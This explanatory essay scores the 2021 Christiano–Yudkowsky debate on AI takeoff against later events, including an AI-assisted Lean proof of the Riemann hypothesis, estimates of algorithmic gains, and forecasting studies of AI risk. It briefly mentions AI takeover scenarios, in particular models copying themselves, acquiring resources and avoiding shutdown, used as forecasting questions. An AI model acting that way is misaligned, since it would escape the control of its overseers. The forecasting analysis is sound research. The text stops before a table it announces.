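On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general form of it, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The world economy was still growing at a little over 3 percent a year, so the proof came first in the sequence Christiano had been asked about.

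Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Two of those programs have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, reached the same result, and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

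The original version was far too long for anyone to read. But Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also records that on November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. The shorter version proves the same theorems and passed all the same kinds of checks.

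Whether the proof was "automated", the word Christiano used, depends partly on how much of it is Alpöge's. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), credits both him and Claude with a large part. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he identified the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. He singled out a step involving theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. To handle a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* theta lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

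Expert guidance mattered more here than in some other recent AI mathematics. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* drew a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) also credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model.

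A person helped to find the argument, so on the strictest reading Christiano's event has not happened, but that reading seems too narrow. He and Yudkowsky were asking what AI would be able to do before it transformed the economy, and Alpöge says that Claude supplied many of the decisive steps. A human proof could have made the question moot. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, though Masullo said it was far from ready.

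### Did it come out of nowhere?

The proof surprised almost everyone. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Both forecasts appear in Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). On Metaculus, the forecast date was around 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there update rarely, so the best-informed guess was probably earlier, though still well after 2026.

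Yet the proof had clear predecessors, and Williams lists the main ones. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, and in October it released hundreds of results at once, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

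In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner, the evening before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that this wasn't certain, because AI had already proved that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected them. For more than a century, the best fixed limit had been 1/2, which follows from elementary facts about the function. The limit fell to 3/8 in October and to zero in November.

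On that measure, mathematics made two enormous jumps in six weeks, and nobody could have predicted either by extrapolating from the earlier limits. But the difficulty of the problems AI was solving climbed steeply over six months. The transatlantic speed record showed the same pattern, with a sudden jump on one measure and visible progress on another. The competition among companies also fits Christiano's view. Alpöge's timeline begins with an idea from OpenAI's October release and ends with the full proof on November 16, so a rival laboratory had published one of the proof's ingredients six weeks earlier.

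The order of events also differs from Yudkowsky's illustration, which was only an example. He imagined a proof that persuades someone to invest $50 billion, but companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI before the actual proof appeared.

### How far the proof shifts the odds

Christiano gave the probability of a proof before 7 percent growth, and Yudkowsky gave the probability of one before the end of the world. If Yudkowsky expected no such growth before the end, any proof before the end would also come before the growth, so the two forecasts describe the same event and can be compared directly.

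| Probability on Yudkowsky's view | Probability on Christiano's view | Likelihood ratio | Credit to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the end comes within about five years) | 33% | 1.2 | 0.3 bits |
| 65% (the end is further off) | 33% | 1.95 | 1 bit |
| 90% (what Christiano first supposed) | 33% | 2.7 | 1.4 bits |

The proof favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of 1.2 to 2 on his own figures, which the first two rows use. The five years ended in September 2026, which is a reason to prefer the higher figure, although an end in 2027 or 2028 would hardly count as distant. Yudkowsky thought that growth might reach 7 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, so he hesitated to bet at even 80 percent. If he gave a one-in-ten chance that rapid growth would come before any proof, regardless of how likely a proof was, the range falls to 1.1 to 1.8.

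The proof of the Riemann hypothesis moves the odds only a little because Christiano had given the event one chance in three. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of it, the likelihood ratio could not have been higher than 3. The problem's fame and other people's surprise don't affect this calculation. Tao, the superforecasters and Metaculus users were surprised by the date, but Christiano's question was about which of two events would come first, whatever the date, so a proof in 2045 with growth still at 3 percent would have counted exactly as much.

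The two events together probably favour Yudkowsky by less than the product of this factor and the factor of 2 from the Olympiad, which is between 2.4 and 4. The events are not independent, because both reflect AI becoming good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected.

### A canary, but for what?

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion from the proof than the one from this calculation. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so the uranium is not yet deadly, but the same process may soon enrich it further.

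He also argued that this proof differs from AI's earlier successes because people had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand, whereas the famous problems AI solved earlier may have been just the ones that happened to suit it. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Yudkowsky described solving the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold.

Naming the problem in advance resolves the suspicion about selection, but it does not show that the problem requires the same abilities as AI research. In 2021 Yudkowsky himself thought it might not. The proof alone cannot show which of his two assessments is right. Williams thinks such skill may hardly extend beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, and that models able to solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. But he also thinks that making AI models more capable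 involves similar mathematical work, which would support Yudkowsky.

Snider accepts that AI will probably soon make comparable leaps in AI research, but disagrees that the danger has grown. He thinks people were lucky to get AI that does superhuman research before AI that can act independently across the real world. Companies were training for both, so nobody planned this order. His argument is more about safety than speed, and it would offer little reassurance if the research quickly led to AI that can act independently.

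The uranium comparison is mainly about how soon powerful AI will arrive, while the 2021 dispute was about how abruptly. The two are connected because an early arrival leaves less time for a four-year doubling of the economy to happen first. Christiano connected them too when he said an Olympiad gold would raise both his probability of transformative AI by 2040 and his probability of a hard takeoff. The proof may therefore support a fast takeoff more by moving the expected arrival date earlier than through the factor of 1.2 to 2, but neither man said in advance how large that effect should be.

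## Large gains from single ideas

When Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence for his view, Christiano answered that jumps in performance would probably be more telling. He described a pattern in which adding layers to a neural network stops helping and then "a clever idea makes crazy stuff happen". Events like that would generally favour Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that their absence would make him wonder whether he was in the "Paulverse", the world as Christiano expects it to be. This test could provide evidence against either view while there was still time to notice, unlike a bet on economic growth.

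### The factor of four

Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute. He said smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew, and that in a few years he would find even a fourfold gain very surprising. By "innovation" he meant an idea that takes little work to find compared with the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a hundred start-ups had $10 billion between them and one found a tenfold gain. Christiano said it would, because the successful start-up would have spent only about $100 million.

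The threshold also depends on how crowded the field is. A tenfold gain in machine translation would already have surprised Christiano in 2021. He expected the same to become true of other fields as they grew more crowded, and for tasks that could transform the economy he put the threshold below a factor of two. He admitted that he knew little about translation, but agreed that it would be "a significant strike" against him if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another Google laboratory, by a factor of ten in compute on translation within a year.

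Yudkowsky thought he must have misunderstood the claim, because as stated it seemed extremely likely to let him win. He expected more gains as large as the one from the transformer, and thought AGI would take at least one more big insight and perhaps two to four. He was less sure that people would find such ideas soon. He thought many exist, but that most researchers are paid to do work with more predictable results.

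Researchers measure such a gain by comparing how much compute two methods need for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the *compute-equivalent gain* as *f* if the old method reaches some score with compute *C* and the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*.

The size of the gain can depend on which score is used for the comparison. One can measure how little compute the new method needs to match the old method's best score, or how much more compute the old method would need to match the new method's best score. The first test is stricter because researchers have already tuned the old method for the scale at which it set its record. Far beyond that scale, the old method may stop improving altogether, which makes the gain look enormous or even infinite. Both men agreed that matching an old score with a tenth of the compute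 was harder. Yudkowsky expects techniques to saturate, so an old method's failure to catch up would impress him less.

The new system also has to be compared with a rival from the same date. Yudkowsky said that papers often claim tenfold savings, but typically against the best system of two years earlier. He doubted that any company would publish the strict comparison for an expensive model, since that would require training the new method at the old, smaller scale. Christiano's fallback was to estimate how much performance improves when a model gets ten times bigger, and to compare that with the new system's margin over its rival.

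### What was the transformer worth?

Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed the test when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Most earlier language systems were recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best-known type. These process a text one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words together and learns which of them are relevant to one another.

Christiano first guessed it would not pass. Then he looked at the original paper, which compares training compute on two translation tasks, and read the gain as roughly 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French. He said this surprised him given everything he knew and was evidence against his view, though only one data point among many. Although the figure supported his own view, Yudkowsky advised Christiano to have someone check it, because surprising claims in papers are wrong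 more often than unsurprising ones.

Christiano kept his forecast. A small group had produced the transformer, but he thought its gain was much smaller than AlexNet's and expected later gains to be smaller still. If teams of 10 or 20 people were still finding hundredfold savings as transformative AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected.

Other estimates of the transformer's value vary just as widely:

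| Comparison with earlier networks | Gain |
|---|---|
| Predicting text, Christiano's reading of a 2020 paper | About 3 |
| English to French, 2017 | About 10 |
| English to German, 2017 | About 100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, easier target | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, harder target | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 levels of compute | About 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 levels of compute | 352 |

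The last four rows differ because the transformer makes better use of extra compute. Suppose the old method's avoidable error is *A*/*C*^*a* and the new one's is *B*/*C*^*b*, with *b* larger than *a*. Then the gain at equal error grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain over LSTMs rises about 63 percent a year as developers roughly quadruple their compute. The figures for large models are extrapolations, because the team's biggest transformer had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many.

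An idea can therefore pass or fail the factor-of-four test depending on when someone applies it. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in 2021, when he asked about an idea that works only slightly better at first but becomes four or ten times as efficient a couple of years later, once others have added the refinements it needs. He suspected Christiano would regard those refinements as the whole point.

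Gundlach and colleagues tested something close to this by removing four later refinements from a modern transformer. The stripped version needed more compute, but it improved with scale almost as steeply. So most of the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs came from the original idea and more compute, which supports Yudkowsky's account of where the gain comes from. The timing of the gain fits Christiano's view better, because the advantage grew over years as companies spent more.

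### EfficientZero

EfficientZero, a program by university researchers, learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play per game. Its average scores relative to human players were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best with that amount of play. By Yudkowsky's count, it had used 100,000 frames of play, while DeepMind had trained its own game-learning program, MuZero, on 200 million. In early November 2021, he wrote that, if true, this was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" in the research most relevant to AGI, where DeepMind had made a substantial effort.

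The ratio of 2,000 was an upper limit, because MuZero had reached higher scores with the extra play. Yudkowsky knew this and dismissed the ratio of scores as equally meaningless. He wanted to know how much play the older method would need to match EfficientZero. Gwern extrapolated a graph in the paper and estimated that it would need about four times as much. Yudkowsky emailed the first author, who replied that the team had not measured it.

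Christiano replied that a fourfold gain was in line with the benchmark's history. He guessed that the best method had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again. A program from a smaller academic group, rather than MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play. That program was better at predicting what would happen in a game but, unlike MuZero, did not plan ahead by searching through possible moves. EfficientZero combined the two approaches and added some other improvements. Christiano thought that just combining the older methods would have beaten the record.

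He added that few people were working on the problem and that it had little economic value. He considered it at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. If DeepMind had recently tried as hard as the new team and failed, he would have given the new team only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress, and its success would have been some evidence against his view.

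Yudkowsky answered that the line of research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected, and Christiano agreed that his own view assumes it will be less neglected.

When Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate, Yudkowsky said that he had at first imagined a gain of ten to a hundred times. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view. DeepMind, which turned out not to have cared much about this benchmark before, then published similar results. Christiano pointed out that his view had favoured all of these boring outcomes. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won a "Bayes point", but said that even if progress were jerky, Christiano would win a little credit most weeks, while Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

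Yudkowsky also told Karnofsky that the size of the gain was not central to how he imagined the end. He was drafting a story in which Google Brain publishes what looks like a 20 percent improvement. Someone adapts it so that an AI can keep learning while it acts, which had not worked at all before, and events then get out of control. A test with a threshold of four would miss that idea. A run of large gains would still be evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but their absence is weaker evidence against it than he had suggested in September.

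### Reasoning training since 2024

The training behind reasoning models is the strongest candidate since the debate for a large gain from a single idea. OpenAI made the first such model, o1, in 2024 by using reinforcement learning to improve its intermediate steps. Language models were by then the most crowded field in AI, so Christiano's exception for neglected problems should not apply.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against the compute used in pre-training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o,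 o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9-fold on a test of PhD-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude models gave estimates between 1 and 100, with a central value near 10. Ho and Berg think this was plausibly a larger gain than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks.

The new stage, reasoning training, was also cheap at first. In a January 2025 essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains". Those figures may have been only illustrative, but Ho and Berg think it added less than 20 percent to the models' training compute.

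On these numbers, an idea that took few resources, in a crowded field, produced a gain more than twice Christiano's threshold. Three years earlier, he had said that a fourfold gain would soon be very surprising. He also expected each big idea to bring a smaller gain than the last, and this one shows no sign of that. He had listed a gain equal to that from a tenfold larger model, on tasks that look economically valuable, as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Programming is such a task, and reasoning models improved at it a great deal.

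There are two reasons to discount the estimate. It uses the easier form of the test, which asks what the old method would need to reach the new score. Reasoning models also spend more compute on each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking as without it. Epoch AI found that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2, so the training alone falls just short of four.

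People disagree about whether to make that deduction. In a discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant compared it to complaining that later models are more likely to use transformers. Unlike the transformer, longer thinking adds a cost to every answer. But earlier models benefited much less from extra thinking time, so crediting the idea with only the training gain seems too strict.

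The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and models gained little at guessing where someone took a photograph or at writing fiction. The method helps most where a computer can check the answer.

Christiano had also left some room for an event like this, saying he might expect one innovation on any given important task that helped as much as making the model ten times larger, as long as most progress came from elsewhere. OpenAI's advantage also did not last, as one would expect in a competitive industry. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, and other laboratories followed.

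Reinforcement learning for written reasoning counts against Christiano by his own standard. Someone defending him could argue that few people were working on it, even though language models were a crowded field. A commenter on the 2021 debate had warned that almost any surprise can be excused this way. For example, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Christiano replied that he was counting progress on goals many people cared about, whatever technology achieved it, and that upsets from uncrowded approaches were a small share of that progress. By that standard, the relevant field is language models as a whole.

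The strength of this evidence depends on probabilities that neither man gave. If "very surprising" meant a one in ten chance and Yudkowsky's expectation of further big wins meant one in two, a clear case would favour his view by a factor of five. The factor here is smaller because the training on its own may not pass the threshold. This is still among the better pieces of evidence for his view since 2021.

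### A few large ideas and many small ones

One famous success cannot show how much of AI's progress comes from single ideas. Christiano thought that forecasting the final stage of AI progress depended mainly on how much came from unpredictable innovations or small groups, and how much from scaling up and steady, incremental work.

Earlier research attributed most algorithmic progress to steady work. According to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, which summarises a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, the transformer was worth almost two years of the field's algorithmic progress. By that estimate, most of the progress over the period came from other ideas.

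Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by testing past changes experimentally. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so together the changes cut compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual gains. The team then extrapolated the results to 2023 levels of compute and added published estimates for techniques it had not tested.

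| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row is a correction that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Developers had been following a 2020 paper that advised them to put most extra compute into larger models. The DeepMind team showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. This correction is the only large item in the table that came after the 2021 debate, and it falls just under Christiano's threshold of four. Its value grows with scale, as the transformer's does, so it has probably passed the threshold since. But finding it took a costly series of large training runs, so it is a poor example of a cheap idea.

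Steven Byrnes, who objected to Christiano's revenue argument, reviewed the same history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer and that correction, improvements to the core learning method have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from engineering.

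Better data may matter even more than that. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared model designs from GPT-2 onwards with datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that the data improvements made the larger difference. In 2019, developers used web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 they were filtering scrapes of the entire internet, for instance by training a second model to predict which text would help. Such gains come from a lot of curation and testing, which is closer to Christiano's steady work than to a single insight.

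Amodei wrote in the same January 2025 essay, also quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that every leading company regularly finds savings of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and "every once in a while" about 10 times. If he is right, researchers were still finding ideas well above Christiano's threshold in the most crowded part of AI. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the chips spend less of their time on useful work, and clever programming then restores the old rate. The company might record a gain of 1.5 times, although an outsider would see only more chips. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training these models, but Amodei didn't list the ideas, so outsiders can't check his claim.

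All these estimates are rough, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions can move them by close to a factor of ten. Taken at face value, they give an approximate answer to Christiano's question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over the decade. Multiplying that by their 3,360-fold algorithmic gain and comparing logarithms attributes about two thirds of the combined growth to compute, a quarter to the transformer, and a tenth to all other algorithmic changes. Most of the growth came from scaling up, as Christiano expected. But most of the rest came from the transformer, a single idea from a small team, rather than from many small improvements. The calculation leaves out reasoning training, which would increase the share from big ideas.

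Byrnes draws a conclusion that neither man drew in 2021. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best performance a given approach allows, a position he loosely associates with Christiano, and that the small gains within the transformer era support it. He expects a sudden takeoff for the same reason. If a quite different kind of AI replaces language models, its developers may also get most of the available performance early, with few years of gradual improvement before it becomes dangerous. He does not regard the history of language models as strong evidence for this, but his argument implies that small gains from ideas within one approach are a poor guide to what happens when the approach changes.

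### More layers or a new architecture?

GPT-3 often seemed not to grasp what it was writing about. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected this failing to disappear before the end, but Yudkowsky said that fixing it would take a big architectural innovation and not just "Stack More Layers", as he called scaling up the existing design. Christiano didn't think a core of generality was missing. He thought that more layers, and perhaps a change in the *loss* (the quantity that training tries to reduce), would be enough.

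By 2026, AI was contributing many of the steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to argue that the best models still have GPT-3's failing. They improved through new training methods as well as added layers. Companies first used human feedback to make models follow instructions, then added reasoning training. In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said another age of research was beginning (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

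Yudkowsky was therefore right that scaling would need to be supplemented, but he seems to have been wrong about what kind of supplement it would need. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that all models at the time still used the basic transformer. Reasoning training changes what the network learns to do rather than how its layers connect, which is close to the change of loss function that Christiano had allowed for. Leading companies no longer publish their designs in full, so a later change in architecture could have gone unnoticed.

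Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried to agree in advance on which innovations would count as large. Christiano named possible innovations and Yudkowsky classified them, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to go further because he did not want to tell people which ideas might work. He called layers that solve optimisation problems internally a big change. He considered letting a model look things up in a much longer text borderline. It would count as large if the text became a hundred times longer, but not if it became three times longer. He called Transformer-XL, a 2019 design that carries information from one passage to the next, a large change that had not had a large effect. Christiano observed that, by these standards, there was already more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky answered that it is easy to find a big change to try, but much harder to find one that works.

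One item on Christiano's list was a network that takes random internal actions and learns from reward which ones to repeat. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he was picturing it correctly, but said it sounded large. Reasoning training resembles it fairly closely, since the model samples its own intermediate steps and reinforcement learning favours the ones that lead to good answers. It therefore fits both Christiano's forecast of more layers with a different loss and Yudkowsky's forecast of a large change. Christiano had suggested avoiding such disputes by judging an idea by how much compute it saves rather than how novel it looks.

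## Later organised searches for dividing questions

Christiano and Yudkowsky made up their test questions as they talked, and often disagreed about what a question meant before either had answered it. Others have since looked for dividing questions more methodically, by writing down how to settle each question and collecting probabilities from everyone. The most careful also calculated in advance how far each answer should change people's minds.

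### Seven predictions for 2026

An early attempt, in late 2021, was barely more organised than the debate itself. A LessWrong commenter noted that the two men had not agreed on bets, and asked readers in both camps for the concrete predictions on which they differed most from the other side. The commenter suggested a limit of about 2026, which was soon but which almost anyone would expect to come before the end of the world. A reader who leaned towards Christiano replied with seven predictions, and the table shows scores for the five clearest.

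| Prediction for 2026 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does at least half of the programming that people would have done in 2019 | Probably true at AI companies, unmeasured elsewhere |
| Humanoid household robots are on sale, but limited and rare | True: the company 1X began taking orders for one in October 2025 |
| Between 10 and 70 percent of US car trips are self-driving | False |
| Chatbots regularly pass Turing tests | True for five-minute tests, undecided for harder ones |
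| World output is not significantly above its trend | True |

The self-driving forecast was far off. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, far fewer than the car trips Americans make in a day. Even if every Tesla in the country counted as self-driving, that would be only a few million cars out of nearly 300 million.

The commenter who had asked for predictions offered to bet against the four about programming, robots, cars and chatbots. The robot bet soon became less appealing, because a flashy but useless machine that sold a few units would have counted. The reader also made the growth forecast more precise, predicting that a reputable institution would claim that AI had added at least 0.5 percent to American or world output. The commenter then found that this had already happened two years before the prediction, in a 2019 article that gave the accounting firm PwC's estimate of $2 trillion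 for the previous year, or more than 2 percent of world output.

These results provide almost no evidence about takeoff. The reader gave no probabilities, and the two mostly disagreed about how fast AI would improve, not how smoothly. Yudkowsky would also have predicted that world output would stay near its trend.

### Ranking questions by how far they move beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developed a way to find better questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how the group tried it on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023:

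1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, in this case that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
2. The expert names earlier events that are at least 10 percent likely and would change that probability a lot. The events usually form a path through three successive dates, and the expert can judge a later event on the assumption that an earlier one has happened.
3. Researchers turn each event into a question with a deadline and exact rules for settling it.
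4. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the final outcome would be with and without it.
5. Researchers rank the questions by how far the answer should move a forecaster's belief on average.

The last step uses a quantity called the *value of information*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, illustrates it with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent. If it doesn't, her probability must fall to 15.7 percent, because the weighted average of the two must equal her present 20 percent (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20). On average, learning the answer will move her probability by 5.6 percentage points (0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3).

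FRI's measure replaces percentage points with a logarithmic distance, because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a change from 15 to 18 percent. If *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one, the distance is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of information is the average of this distance over the two answers, weighted by how likely each is. For Alice it is 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088, or about 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits to her, so the question gives her about 2 percent of what a perfect oracle would. That may sound tiny, but in the same study, some of the highest-ranked questions for people worried about AI scored about the same.

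Because the measure weights each answer by its probability, a shocking event scores low if the forecaster thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Many of the signs that Christiano and Yudkowsky named in 2021, such as a $10 trillion AI project, had this weakness.

McCaslin's team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then supplied the probabilities. The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten, and among questions due to resolve by 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative.

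The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, which scored 6.3 percent of an oracle's value. Revenue from deep learning came third, with 1.7 percent. The best question from the forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent, and a well-known bet on a strict Turing test scored 0.27 percent. Revenue was also among the more useful subjects in the 2021 debate. In this search, it was about six times as informative as the Turing test to eight people thinking about extinction.

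The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because the team picked the comparison questions by popularity from forecasting sites, which do not choose questions for their bearing on human extinction. The comparison therefore shows that popular questions are poor signs of distant risk. It does not show that structured interviews work better than a long argument between two well-informed people. There were also few forecasters, and they made some of their estimates in a minute or less.

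### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, FRI had people who disagreed about the risk from AI search together for dividing questions, a method called *adversarial collaboration*. Eleven participants, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, were worried about AI. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent.

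The participants had far more help than Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31. Moderators ran about 35 hour-long video calls in which one person from each side had to summarise the other's view and then suggest questions. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions.

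Hardly anyone changed their mind about the risk of an existential catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

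The best dividing question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers paired each sceptic with each worried participant and calculated how much the answer should narrow the gap between them. The table shows the median pair by that measure, under the study's pseudonyms.

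| | Risk now | Chance of such a finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, worried | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | – | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The question narrows the gap on average only because both think a negative answer is more likely, and that would reassure Yael. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22 percent chance of a positive answer, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The study's logarithmic measure gives 21.5. By either measure, the best of 250 ideas would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point on average, or roughly 5 percent.

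That figure is for a single question. Nobody asked participants how they would respond if several surprising events happened together, so a basket of questions like the one Cotra proposed in 2021 might explain more. But the events would probably be related, so their combined effect would be less than the sum of their separate effects.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the worried group from at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, halving their risk estimates. The median sceptic would not react at all to the researchers' change, so that question would push the two groups further apart on average.

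The forecasts of how people would change their minds may not be reliable. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median forecast was that they would put the risk of catastrophe at 37 percent if this happened. After an hour's thought, the figure was 17 percent, so an event they had expected to raise their estimate was now expected to lower it slightly. Worried participants also said that new AI policies would often make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

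*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects that a shared list of questions may miss the cause of a disagreement, because people who disagree often divide up the world differently. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this problem when they tried to agree on which AI innovations were large. The post suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of another person's model, which would at least show whether the two people disagree about the probabilities or about what belongs in the model.

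### Worry about AI and belief in a jump

These studies divided people by how much they worried about AI, not by whether they expected gradual or sudden progress. McCaslin's team, for example, sorted its interviewees by their estimates of the risk and of how soon powerful AI would arrive. Christiano and Yudkowsky would probably both have been in the worried group, so the results cannot show directly which of them is right.

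The two disagreements overlap. Asked for the sceptics' best arguments, Stella, a worried participant, wrote that very continuous progress might avoid catastrophe by default, because a single AI could not easily seize control if many others were nearly as capable and had reasons to stop it. A gradualist who accepts this argument would worry less, but gradualists can still be very worried, as Christiano is.

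Some of the questions also resemble those of the 2021 debate. The table gives each group's median probability and the resulting likelihood ratios.

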